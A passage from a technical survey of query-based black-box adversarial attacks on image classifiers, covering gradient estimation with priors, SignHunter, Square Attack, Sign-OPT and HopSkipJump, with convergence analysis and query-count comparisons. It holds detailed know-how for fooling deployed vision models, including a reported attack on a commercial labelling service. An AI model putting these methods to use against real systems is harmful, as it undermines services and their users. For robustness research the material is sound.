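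When the cosine is 0.1, however, the 50 random directions supply only 3% of the alignment. Without them, the method would be a transfer attack that uses queries only to check the slope of the target's loss along p, and it would stall once that loss stopped rising along p. The random directions keep the expected alignment at or above k/d, however bad the surrogate becomes. The attacker can also add more surrogates, using one query for each.

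### From alignment to speed

To connect alignment with the number of steps, Cheng and colleagues consider the minimisation of a function f, which for an attacker is the classification loss with its sign reversed. Let f be M-smooth, and let v be a direction of length 1 with a positive slope. A step of size η against v satisfies

f(x − ηv) ≤ f(x) − η⟨g, v⟩ + Mη²/2

The right-hand side is lowest at η = ⟨g, v⟩/M, where the guaranteed decrease is ⟨g, v⟩²/2M. A step along the true gradient would guarantee a decrease of ‖g‖²/2M, and a step along v guarantees that amount multiplied by the alignment of v. With an alignment of 0.01, the guaranteed decrease per step is therefore one hundredth of what the true gradient would give.

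If f is also convex, its gradient can't be short while the function is still far above its minimum, so these decreases add up to a bound on the whole run. Let R be the greatest distance to the minimiser from any point with a value no higher than the starting one. If the expected alignment is at least a at every step, then after T steps the expected gap between f and its minimum is at most

2MR² / (a(T + 1))

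With k random directions, a equals k/d. Doubling k halves the number of steps but doubles the queries per step, so the bound on total queries does not depend on k.

With a prior, the choice of k matters. If D stayed at 0.01, one query along p would guarantee nearly as much progress as the 51 queries in the worked case, so a very small k would give the best bound for a given number of queries. But no theorem guarantees that a surrogate's D won't fall. For an arbitrary prior, PRGF has the same guaranteed rate per step as k random directions but needs one more query per step.

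The paper gives a further result for the historical prior, where p is the direction of the previous estimate. This is the time prior of the bandit attack, except that the attacker spends a query to remeasure the slope along the old estimate instead of adding new measurements to it. If each step is a fraction s of the ideal size, at least (1 − s)² of one estimate's alignment carries over to the next prior. At s = 1 this bound is zero, because an ideal step may use up all the progress available in its direction.

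At s = 0.02, about 96% carries over, and the alignment builds up to roughly 25 times k/d. Steps this short make only about 1/25 of the progress per unit of alignment, but the higher alignment makes up for almost all of the difference. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for smooth convex functions and s between k/(d − 1) and 1, the historical prior keeps the rate within a constant factor of the rate for random directions with ideal steps. This is useful because an attacker rarely knows M and so can't calculate the ideal step.

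### Acceleration with a prior

The error bound for Nesterov and Spokoiny's accelerated random search (ARS) falls as 1/T² instead of 1/T. ARS keeps a second point that accumulates gradient estimates over the whole run, and the proof requires those estimates to equal the true gradient on average. PRGF estimates don't, because they include the full slope along p but on average only k/(d − 1) of the rest of the gradient. *PARS*, the prior-guided version by Cheng and colleagues, therefore uses the PRGF estimate only for the immediate step. For the second point, it scales up the random part of the estimate by (d − 1)/k, which removes the bias but increases the variance.

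PARS is never slower than ARS in the bound, but it gains less from a good prior than the unaccelerated method does. In the worked case, the prior cuts the number of steps in the bound by a factor of 30 without acceleration and about 5.5 with it. PARS also requires D to set its step sizes. The practical implementation approximates these step sizes, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied the effect of this approximation well.

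All of these convergence proofs assume an unconstrained problem with a smooth convex function and exact slopes. An attack on a neural network doesn't meet these conditions, because the loss is not convex and the image has to stay inside a ball. The single-step inequality needs only smoothness, so higher alignment still guarantees more progress per step on a smooth non-convex loss, provided that projection back into the ball doesn't undo the step. The inequality doesn't bound the number of queries needed to change the label.

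Cheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images with k = 20. They tested only the historical prior because the 2019 paper had already shown that surrogates help. The table gives the median number of queries for each of three step-size settings, where they tested it.

| Method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 777 | 1,596 | – |
| ARS | 735 | 1,386 | – |
| PRGF, historical prior | 484 | 572 | 704 |
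| PARS, historical prior | 484 | 550 | 726 |

The historical prior reduced the number of queries by 38% at the largest step size. Halving the step size doubled the number of queries for random directions but raised it by only 18% for PRGF, much as the theory of convex functions suggests. Acceleration made almost no difference once the attack used the prior. The query counts imply that the median attack took between 22 and 76 steps, which may be too few for a faster asymptotic rate to matter. Cheng and colleagues offer this explanation and a second one, that ARS is not guaranteed to be faster on non-convex problems.

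### Gradient estimation as policy optimisation

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used ideas from reinforcement learning to look for better ways to reuse queries. In policy optimisation, an agent draws its actions from a probability distribution, called the policy, and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase its expected reward. In the single-step case, the agent takes only one action and receives one reward.

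To turn gradient estimation into this problem, let the policy be a normal distribution centred at the current image x with standard deviation h. An action is a perturbed image x + hu, and the reward is minus the value of the function f that the optimiser wants to reduce. The expected cost is then the smoothed function f_h(x), the same one that Gaussian smoothing optimises. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, estimates its gradient from k actions as

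(1/k)·Σ ((f(x + hu_i) − b)/h)·u_i

The baseline b affects the variance of the estimate but not its mean. Setting b = f(x) gives the forward-difference estimate.

Qiu and colleagues call the connection previously unrecognised, but Ilyas and colleagues derived the NES attack from the same underlying identity in 2018. The main new idea is therefore to treat f(x) as one of many possible baselines. Qiu and colleagues show that for random directions of length 1, the gradient estimate varies least when the baseline is the average of f over the perturbed points. Their algorithm, ZoAR, estimates this average from the values it has just measured, so it does not need to query f at x.

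An averaged baseline can improve on forward differences only when the answers are noisy or the loss curves over the distance h. On an exactly linear loss with normally distributed directions, k queries with an averaged baseline give an estimate of the same quality as k − 1 forward differences, which also take k queries.

ZoAR also keeps a buffer of the queries from the last N steps and reuses them in each estimate, as reinforcement-learning methods reuse experience gathered under earlier policies. With k new queries per step, each estimate uses Nk queries. The expected value of the estimate is the mean of the smoothed gradients at the last N points, so it is biased as an estimate of the gradient at the current point. A longer buffer reduces the variance but increases this bias, and large steps also increase the bias.

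The shared baseline adds another error when h is small. Suppose the buffer covers two steps and f fell by 0.1 between them. The baseline lies about halfway, so every older value is about 0.05 too high. With h = 0.001, as in the NES attack, dividing by h adds about 50 to the weight of each old direction, which is far larger than a slope of 1. With h = 0.5 it adds only about 0.1. The bandit attack avoids this error by taking each difference between two queries made at the same step.

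Qiu and colleagues attacked a convolutional network trained on MNIST and counted iterations until the first success, averaged over five runs. With the optimiser ZO-AdaMM, the forward-difference method needed 6,530 iterations, ZoAR without the buffer 3,260, and full ZoAR 1,100. With R-AdaZO, an optimiser that already reduces scatter, the counts were 2,330, 1,240 and 856. Without the buffer, ZoAR's averaged baseline roughly halved the iterations under both optimisers.

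### Adding curvature

Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, extended the method to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction, so an optimiser can take longer steps where the slope stays steady. Differentiating the smoothed function twice gives

∇²f_h(x) = (1/h²)·E[(f(x + hu) − b)(uuᵀ − I)]

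Any fixed baseline b again leaves the estimator's expectation unchanged, and b = 0 and b = f(x) reproduce known estimators. If b is the average value f_h(x), the identity matrix I drops out of the expectation. The new method, ZoVH, uses this form with the same buffer of past queries and estimates both the gradient and the Hessian from the same function values. Its step is still a weighted sum of the queried directions, with weights adjusted for the estimated curvature.

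On a two-layer convolutional network for MNIST, the forward-difference method needed an average of 1,629 iterations over ten runs, ZoAR with a four-step buffer needed 538, and ZoVH with the same buffer needed 403. Using curvature thus reduced iterations by 25% relative to ZoAR, whereas the averaged baseline and the buffer had already reduced them by 67%. With three queries per iteration, the buffer held at most 12 function values, while the Hessian of a function of 784 pixels has over 300,000 distinct entries. Reusing queries also does harm late in a run. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with ZoVH, a two-step buffer sped up convergence but lowered the final accuracy on most tasks, which they attribute to bias from old queries. An attacker who stops at the first changed label may avoid most of this harm.

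Neither paper's attack results include a surrogate prior or the bandit attack, and iteration counts are only an indirect measure of how many queries an attacker would save. The networks were also small, with about 190 times fewer inputs than ResNet-50. The 2026 attack used h = 0.5, so the perturbed images were at a distance of about 14 from x. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. The loss is far from linear over such distances, so an averaged baseline has much more to correct than in an ImageNet attack with h = 0.001.

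## Attacks that search without estimating a gradient

NES, the bandit attack and their relatives estimate a gradient and pass it to an optimiser. Another family of score-based attacks works without estimating a gradient. The attacker changes the image, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss moved in the desired direction. Several of these attacks need far fewer queries than NES, although NES is close to the best possible gradient estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge.

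### Steps along perpendicular directions

The simplest of them is SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker fixes a step size η and a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, then repeats this loop until the class changes:

1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Add ηq to the image and query the model. If the probability of the correct class has fallen, keep the change.
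3. Otherwise, subtract ηq instead and query again. If the probability has fallen, keep this change.
4. If neither change helps, discard q.

Because the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the perturbation an l2 length of η√T after T kept steps. With η = 0.2, an attacker can therefore keep up to 625 steps without exceeding a radius of 5. This limits the distortion but does not guarantee that the class will change.

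Each direction can be one colour value of one pixel, or a wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine waves. The wave version, SimBA-DCT, starts with the coarsest eighth of the waves. On ResNet-50, a step one way or the other lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the coarse waves, but for only 73% of the single-pixel directions. The coarse waves also lowered it more steeply.

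*DP-TRAE* (2025) distinguishes SimBA from gradient estimation because SimBA acts directly on the outcome of each trial, but the difference is smaller than this suggests. Suppose the probability changes linearly and its slopes along the directions are roughly normal. Then one of the two signs always works, and the first guess is right half the time, so each direction takes 1.5 queries on average (Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 per update). The total displacement is a sum of directions weighted by the signs of their slopes, which makes it a crude gradient estimate. After T directions and 1.5T queries, its alignment with the gradient is about 0.64·T/d, while NES reaches T/d with 2T queries. Per query, that is 0.42/d for SimBA and 0.5/d for NES, so SimBA has no advantage on a linear loss unless its directions suit the model.

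The coarse waves suit most images, but they limit the attack on others. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, SimBA-DCT needed a median of 4,854 queries and failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000. When SimBA changed single pixels instead, the median was 7,038 and every attack succeeded. Tiles limit the bandit attack similarly, because they also exclude fine detail from the search.

Guo and colleagues also used SimBA to attack Google's commercial image-labelling service, trying to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. They succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries per image, which cost $7.50 at the time.

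### Choosing a corner of the ball

A linear loss over an l-infinity ball is highest at a corner, where every coordinate has moved by the full ε, a fact that SimBA does not use. Moon, An and Song (2019) found that white-box PGD also ends mostly at corners on real networks, so in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* they search only the corners. The attacker then has to choose the set S of coordinates that move up by ε, while all others move down by ε, to maximise the resulting loss F(S).

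With d coordinates there are 2^d possible sets, so the attacker starts with large blocks of pixels that move together. For Inception v3, blocks of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours give only 192 choices. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with every block at −ε. Measure how much the loss rises when each block alone switches to +ε, and rank the blocks by this gain.
2. Take the top block and measure its gain again, given the switches made so far.
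3. If the gain is positive and still at least as large as the next one on the list, switch the block. If it has dropped below the next one, return the block to the list with its new gain.
4. When no positive gain remains at the top, run the same procedure in reverse to find blocks that should switch back.
5. Split each block into four and repeat.

In practice, Moon and colleagues process the blocks in batches of 64, so the attacker starts changing the image before measuring all 192 blocks. The median successful attack took 237 queries, not many more than the 192 needed to measure every block once.

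Step 3 saves queries by trusting old measurements. This is safe if F is submodular, meaning that a block's gain can only shrink as other blocks switch to +ε:

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B) whenever A is contained in B and i is outside B

An old gain is then an upper limit on the current one, so a block whose current gain exceeds every old gain on the list must be the best choice. Moon and colleagues show that F is not submodular in general. Their counterexample has two coordinates and the loss log(1 + e^(a + b)), where a and b are the changes to the coordinates and ε = 1. Switching one coordinate from −1 to +1 raises the loss by 0.57, and switching the other afterwards raises it by more, 1.43. This loss is the cross-entropy of a simple linear classifier, so submodularity can fail even for linear models.

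They prove a weaker guarantee for functions that are only approximately submodular. Let C be the best set, and let S be a set that no single switch can improve. If F is never negative, then either S or its complement reaches a loss of at least

(F(C) + ξλ)/3

provided that this expression is not negative. Here λ is zero or negative and measures the worst violation of diminishing returns by any pair of blocks, and ξ is a count that grows with the square of the number of blocks. For 192 blocks, with S and C each containing half of them, ξ is about 9,200. The bound is therefore useless unless the worst violation is below about 1/9,200 of the best loss. In the two-coordinate example it was 41%. The theorem also covers a search that has run until no switch helps, while the attack makes one pass in each direction at each block size.

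The search can work without submodularity. In the counterexample, it still finds the best corner because each switch raises the loss regardless of the other. Submodularity matters less than whether the *sign* of a block's gain depends on the other blocks. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 48.0% of images, slightly more than the 47.2% for white-box PGD with 20 steps.

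### Flipping signs in halves

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which also searches corners. The attacker guesses the sign of every gradient entry and queries the image shifted by ε in that pattern. The attacker then flips all the signs and keeps the flip if the loss rises, and repeats this test on each half of the coordinates, each quarter, and so on down to single coordinates.

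Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe this as estimating the signs of the gradient. They prove that, if the loss is linear over the step, about 2d queries are enough to do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method. This works because the last round tests every coordinate separately, so the attacker ends up with every sign right. For Inception v3, this takes over 500,000 queries, more than 50 times the 10,000 allowed in their experiments. With 10,000 queries, the attacker can finish the rounds down to groups of about 66 coordinates, which takes 8,191 flips.

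The gain from those rounds depends on the structure of the gradient. If the gradient's entries are independent and normally distributed and the loss is linear, the shift found after testing K groups of equal size achieves on average √(K/d) of the largest possible rise in the loss. For K = 4,096, that is about 12%. NES achieves the same 12% with 4,096 mirrored pairs, and both methods take about 8,190 queries. Halving is therefore no better than random directions when the gradient has no pattern.

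If the derivatives within each group all have the same sign and the initial guess is uniform within each group, the same queries gain 100%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say that SignHunter needs no data-dependent prior, but they suggest a starting guess of all +1. With that start, flipping groups of neighbouring coordinates exploits the tendency of nearby derivatives to have the same sign. A random start would mix the signs within each group and lose this benefit.

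SignHunter also tests shifts of the full ε, so every query is itself an attempt at an adversarial example, whereas NES's small probes rarely change the class. On an ordinary MNIST network with ε = 0.3, SignHunter succeeded on every image after an average of 12 queries. On an ImageNet network trained to resist transfer attacks, 20 queries raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6%, and 1,000 raised it to 90.8%.

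Searching corners suits l2 attacks less well. To stay within an l2 limit, SignHunter changes every coordinate by the same amount, ε/√d, although an l2 attacker could change a few coordinates much more. On ImageNet with an l2 limit, the bandit attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter to reach any success rate above about 35%. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison with the fast gradient sign method to sign searches that use only predicted labels.

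### Random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) dropped the fixed grid and the fixed order of tests in *Square Attack*. Their l-infinity attack lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each colour in each stripe.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
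3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square, replacing the earlier change there.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise restore the old values.
5. Repeat from step 2, using smaller squares as the attack proceeds.

Each square initially covers 5% of the image, and the attacker halves that area eight times over 10,000 queries. On Inception v3, each square's side shrinks from 67 pixels to 4. Unlike SimBA, the attack can revisit any region, so it can undo a change that later proves harmful.

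The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters at every position. A change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window, and for a given number of pixels, a square contains the most such windows. With 36 pixels and 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14 and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. Using one sign throughout the square also helps. If the derivative is constant over a square of side h, one sign adds up all h² contributions, while independent signs mostly cancel and leave a sum of order h, which is about 50 times smaller when h = 50.

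The convergence proof treats the attack as random search, a method from the 1960s. Let f be the M-smooth loss the attacker wants to lower, and let δ be a random update with mean zero. The proof starts from the same smoothness inequality as the analysis of PRGF. Since the attacker rejects every update that raises f, the expected decrease per query is at least ½ E|⟨∇f, δ⟩| − (M/2) E‖δ‖². The first term shrinks in proportion to the step size and the second in proportion to its square, so small enough steps make progress on average. If the steps shrink as 1/√T, and no gradient direction is orthogonal to all the updates, the smallest expected gradient length over T steps also falls as 1/√T. The search therefore finds points where the loss is nearly flat, but these need not be adversarial examples.

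The attack's squares do not satisfy the second condition. If the derivatives have equal magnitude but alternate in sign like a checkerboard, the slope along a uniform change to a 2 × 2 square is zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the condition for a variant that picks an independent sign for every pixel and colour. On ResNet-50, this variant needed 153 queries on average, while the original attack needed 73. The proof also omits the projection into the ball and requires the changes to shrink in magnitude, whereas the attack moves pixels between −ε and +ε throughout and shrinks only the squares.

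The bound does not explain the attack's speed, even for the variant it covers. With 67-pixel squares on Inception v3, the constants in the proof imply about 25 times more steps than for uniformly random directions. This is because the proof allows for a gradient concentrated in one small region that most squares would miss, though real gradients are more spread out.

Wang tested whether changing several squares before each query would help. With 16 squares instead of one, the attacker could not tell from a single query which changes helped, and the average number of queries rose from 78 to 194 on ResNet-50 and from 218 to 431 on Inception v3.

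Avoiding gradient estimates does not alone protect an attack from gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network where masking is known to weaken PGD, using an l2 limit of 2.5. The network kept 36.0% accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% against the Square Attack. SimBA and SignHunter did worse than PGD, leaving accuracy at 75.8% and 94.9%. The bandit attack, which does estimate gradients, reduced it to 32.4%. Making large, movable changes seems to matter more here than avoiding gradient estimates.

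### Bayesian optimisation as a bandit

SimBA, SignHunter and the Square Attack use each answer to accept or reject one change, and then keep only the result. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a model of the loss to all the answers so far. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the losses at any set of images as jointly normal. A kernel function gives the covariance between the losses at two images, which falls as the distance between the images grows.

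After T queries with losses y, the predicted loss at an untried image z is

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀK⁻¹y

where K holds the covariances between the queried images and k(z) those between z and each of them. (This assumes exact answers and a prior mean of zero.) The model also gives a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near earlier queries and large far from them. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, queries the z with the highest μ(z) + βσ(z), where β sets the weight on uncertainty. With β = 2, an image with a predicted loss of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores 1.6. It beats one with a predicted loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 1.2.

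This is a bandit problem in the full sense, because the action is the perturbation and one query returns its loss. In the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the action is instead a guess at the gradient.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes Bayesian optimisation as practically infeasible in the 268,203 dimensions of Inception v3. This is because the kernel typically depends on the distance between two images, with each coordinate's difference divided by a length scale. If two images differ by one length scale in every coordinate, they are about 518 length scales apart and practically uncorrelated, so querying one gives almost no information about the other.

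Longer length scales make distant images correlated, but they also make the model nearly linear within the ball. If the model also treats every direction as equally likely, the k/d bound applies again.

Attackers therefore search a small space and expand the result. In one example from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020), the search covers 972 numbers, which an inverse Fourier transform turns into a perturbation of 150,528 numbers. The number of queries is also a constraint, because K has 100 million entries after 10,000 queries, and the time needed to invert it by standard methods grows with the cube of the number of queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider Bayesian attacks competitive only at low query counts, and report that the Square Attack beat one even within the first 200 queries.

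*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) uses a known function as a prior guess at the loss and analyses regret using UCB. Such regret bounds assume that the kernel describes the loss correctly, which nobody can check for a black-box network. They also weaken quickly as dimension increases. For a common smooth kernel, the standard UCB bound grows roughly as √(T·(log T)^(d+1)). With T = 1,000 queries and d = 10 dimensions, this exceeds one million, ignoring constants, although the regret cannot exceed 1,000 if losses lie between 0 and 1.

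All the attacks in this section are zeroth-order optimisation in the broad sense, because they improve a loss using only its values. SimBA, the parsimonious attack, SignHunter and the Square Attack are bandit methods only by analogy. Each query resembles pulling a lever, but the attacker keeps no estimate of uncertainty and loses only one query by making a bad choice. Bayesian attacks do choose their queries using bandit theory, but regret is a poor measure of success even for them.

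### Published query counts

The table compares untargeted l-infinity attacks on ImageNet with ε = 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Most of the figures come from tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues. They did not include NES, so the NES rows come from Moon and colleagues and from Wang. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries in successful attacks. The last column is calculated from these figures.

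| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 mean if each failure counts as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, run by Moon and colleagues | 19.7%, 1,660 | – | – | 3,300 |
| NES, run by Wang | 13.2%, 1,763 | 8.7%, 1,335 | 6.5%, 918 | 2,850 |
| Bandit, time prior and tiles | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 | 1,260 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722 | – | – | 860 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 | 570 |
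| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 | 230 |

These figures are mostly from 2019 and 2020, for networks that were already several years old. Small differences between rows mean little, since four teams have tested the bandit attack on Inception v3 in this setting and found failure rates ranging from 3.4% to 8.4%. The Square Attack's lead is much larger than that spread. In Wang's 2022 test it again came first on all three networks, with averages of 217, 78 and 31 queries.

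Andriushchenko and colleagues also found a bug in the bandit attack's published code, which selected the test images without first standardising their pixel values as the networks require. In their corrected runs with an l2 limit, the attack failed on 10.2% of images for VGG-16, compared with 17.2% in the original paper. The bug may therefore partly explain why the attack seemed weak on that network.

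SimBA is an l2 attack, so it does not appear in the table. Guo and colleagues reported that on ResNet-50 SimBA averaged 1,665 queries and SimBA-DCT 1,283, both with about 98% success, while the bandit attack averaged 5,251 with 80.5% success. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reran the comparison with an l2 limit of 5, SimBA-DCT still averaged fewer queries than the bandit attack (582 against 939) but failed on more images (12.7% against 6.8%). If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the bandit attack needs slightly fewer queries on ResNet-50 (about 1,560 against 1,780), far fewer on Inception v3 and more on VGG-16. SimBA has no built-in distance limit, so a fixed radius puts it at some disadvantage. On images where all the tested l2 attacks succeeded, the Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT.

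### How a search can beat the best estimator

This is all consistent with the k/d bound, which concerns only the gradient at one point. An attack needs to find a point in the ball where the label changes, and knowledge about images, networks and the ball can help it find one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured several of these advantages separately on ResNet-50. They first replaced the squares with randomly scattered pixels, gave every pixel and colour an independent sign, and started from random noise instead of stripes. This version exploits no spatial structure, yet it averaged 393 queries with no failures, compared with 1,335 queries and 8.7% failures for NES in Wang's test. Restoring the stripes reduced the median from 132 queries to 48 but left the average almost unchanged. Restoring the squares then reduced the average to 153, and using a single sign per colour reduced it to 73.

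The advantage of the unstructured version probably comes largely from where it starts. If NES spends 100 queries on each step and moves every coordinate by 0.01, it needs at least 500 queries to reach the edge of an l-infinity ball of radius 0.05. The Square Attack starts there. On VGG-16, its median is a single query, so the stripes alone changed the label of at least half the images before the search had begun. Such a low count reveals more about the network's sensitivity to stripes than about how well the attack searches. (The two attacks also used different loss functions, which may account for part of the gap.)

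Large steps should matter less in a smaller ball, where the loss is closer to linear and random changes rarely alter the label. Moon and colleagues' results fit this. On images that NES also solved, the parsimonious attack needed 38% fewer queries than the bandit attack at ε = 0.05, 31% fewer at 0.03 and 19% fewer at 0.01. Its advantage in success rate did not shrink in the same way, and at ε = 0.01 it succeeded on 81.3% of images, compared with 72.4% for the bandit attack and 48.2% for NES.

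## Attacks that see only the predicted label

With label feedback, the attacker sees only a step function that is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. A finite difference of this function is zero unless the two queries fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. A correctly classified image is usually much farther from the boundary than the small finite-difference step h, so NES would estimate a gradient of zero there.

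Label-only attackers therefore work near the boundary, starting from a misclassified image such as heavy noise or a photograph of the target class.

### A random walk along the boundary

Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack in 2018. From a misclassified image close to the boundary, the attacker takes a random sideways step and then a small step towards x. The attacker keeps the result if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise tries another random step.

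Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, say the attack needs many queries because it relies on random sampling and neglects past queries. Both problems appear when the boundary is flat. In 268,203 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves the image only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary, and the step towards x can move it only that far towards the boundary. When a step fails, the opposite step would probably have worked, but the attacker discards this information and draws a new direction.

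### The distance along a ray

In 2019, Minhao Cheng and colleagues turned the label-only attack back into a problem with a continuous objective. Their attack, OPT, searches over directions θ from x. The ray distance ρ(θ) is how far the attacker must move along θ before the label becomes wrong:

ρ(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + λθ/‖θ‖

If the ray never reaches a misclassified image, ρ(θ) is infinite. The direction with the smallest ray distance leads to the nearest adversarial example.

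The attacker measures ρ(θ) by binary search along a ray, between a correctly classified point and a misclassified one. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the interval, so narrowing an interval of length 50 to 0.001 takes 16 queries. If the ray crosses the boundary several times, the search may find a later crossing instead of the first.

Suppose the boundary is flat, lies at distance b from x and has a normal n of length 1. Then

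ρ(θ) = b‖θ‖/⟨n, θ⟩

for every ray that heads towards it. With b = 2 and n = (1, 0), the ray along (1, 1) meets the boundary at distance 2.83 and the ray along (1, 0) meets it at 2. The ray distance changes smoothly between them, although the label itself only jumps.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which ρ has a gradient when the boundary is curved. The margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class must be continuously differentiable, and it must be falling at a non-zero rate where the ray crosses the boundary. The second condition fails if the ray only grazes a misclassified region. A slight turn then makes the ray miss the region, and ρ jumps.

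OPT applies the random-direction estimator to ρ, so each loss evaluation in the original method becomes a binary search. These searches have to be precise. If the gradient of ρ has length 10 and the attacker changes θ by h = 0.001 in a random direction, ρ typically changes by about 0.00002 on an Inception-sized image. Measuring this change to within 10% takes 14 queries, even if the attacker already knows the new distance to within 0.01, so 100 directions take 1,400 queries.

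### One query for the sign of a slope

Sign-OPT, which Minhao Cheng and colleagues published in 2020, replaces each of these searches with a single query. The attacker already knows ρ(θ) and wants to know whether turning the ray towards u would shorten it. The query is the point at the old distance along the new ray:

x + ρ(θ)·(θ + hu)/‖θ + hu‖

If the model misclassifies this point, the new ray has already reached the boundary, so the ray distance has fallen and the sign is −1. Otherwise, the sign is +1.

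In the flat example, adding 0.1 to the first coordinate of the unit vector along (1, 1) turns the ray. At the old distance of 2.83, the new ray passes through (2.13, 1.86), which lies beyond the boundary, so one query shows that the distance to the boundary has fallen. Finding the new distance, 2.66, would take a binary search.

The attacker repeats this for k directions, multiplies each direction by its sign, adds up the results, and moves θ in the direction opposite to the sum. Liu and colleagues give 200 as the usual number of directions. The attacker then chooses a step size by line search and measures the new ray distance by binary search.

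The distance h must be very small because the query point moves along a sphere around x, which curves away from a flat boundary. If the ray meets the boundary at 45 degrees on an Inception-sized image, this curvature outweighs the slope along a typical random direction once h exceeds about 0.004. Almost every answer is then +1, whichever way the ray turns. As the ray approaches the normal, h must be even smaller.

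### Estimating the boundary's normal

HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published in 2020, uses one-bit answers in a similar way without defining a ray distance. At a point on the boundary, the attacker adds many small random vectors and queries each result. The attacker weights each vector by +1 if it leads to a wrong label and by −1 otherwise, then averages them to estimate the boundary's normal, pointing into the misclassified region. The attacker moves along this estimate, then runs a binary search back towards x to find a new boundary point, which is usually closer to x.

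On a flat boundary, the gradient of ρ points opposite to the part of the normal that is perpendicular to the ray. Sign-OPT estimates only that part, while HopSkipJump estimates the whole normal. The rest of the normal lies along the ray, and moving out along the ray achieves nothing because the binary search undoes the move. When the ray is 10 degrees from the normal, only 17% of the normal's length is useful, so HopSkipJump's estimate has a much lower cosine with the useful direction. This may help explain why HopSkipJump leads early and Sign-OPT leads later in the tests by Xu and colleagues. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v4, the mean l2 distance after 2,000 queries was 44.5 for HopSkipJump and 48.2 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, it was 11.7 for HopSkipJump and 8.8 for Sign-OPT.

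### What one-bit answers cost

Exact slopes along k perpendicular directions give an expected alignment of k/d. Ma and colleagues calculated what remains when the attacker knows only the signs. Let β_i be the cosine between the gradient of ρ and the i-th direction. Adding up k perpendicular unit directions with signs gives a vector of length √k, and its inner product with the unit gradient is the sum of the |β_i|. The alignment is therefore

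(1/k)·(Σ|β_i|)² = (1/k)·(Σβ_i² + Σ|β_i||β_j|)

where the last sum runs over all k(k − 1) ordered pairs with i ≠ j. Each β_i² averages 1/d. For the pairs, treat the β_i as the entries of a vector of d independent standard normal draws, divided by the vector's length. The absolute values of two such draws have an average product of 2/π, the squared length averages d, and the length is independent of the direction. Each pair therefore averages 2/(πd), and the expected alignment is

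(1/d)·((2/π)(k − 1) + 1)

For k = 1 this equals 1/d, the same as with exact slopes, because the length of the estimate doesn't matter. For k = 100 it is 64% of k/d, and as k grows that percentage approaches 2/π, or 63.7%. The result assumes that ρ has a gradient at θ and that h is small enough for every sign to be right.

By Ma and colleagues' formula, using signs instead of exact slopes loses just over a third of the accuracy for the same number of directions, though they describe the sacrifice as significant. Signs are far better than exact slopes for the same number of queries. OPT needs 1,400 queries for 100 slopes, and the same number of queries would give 1,400 signs, with about nine times the alignment.

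The formula omits the search for ρ(θ) needed before each round of signs. If that search takes 16 queries, a step with 100 signs uses 116 queries, plus those for the line search. Per query, the label-only estimate is then a little over half as good as a score-based estimate from forward differences.

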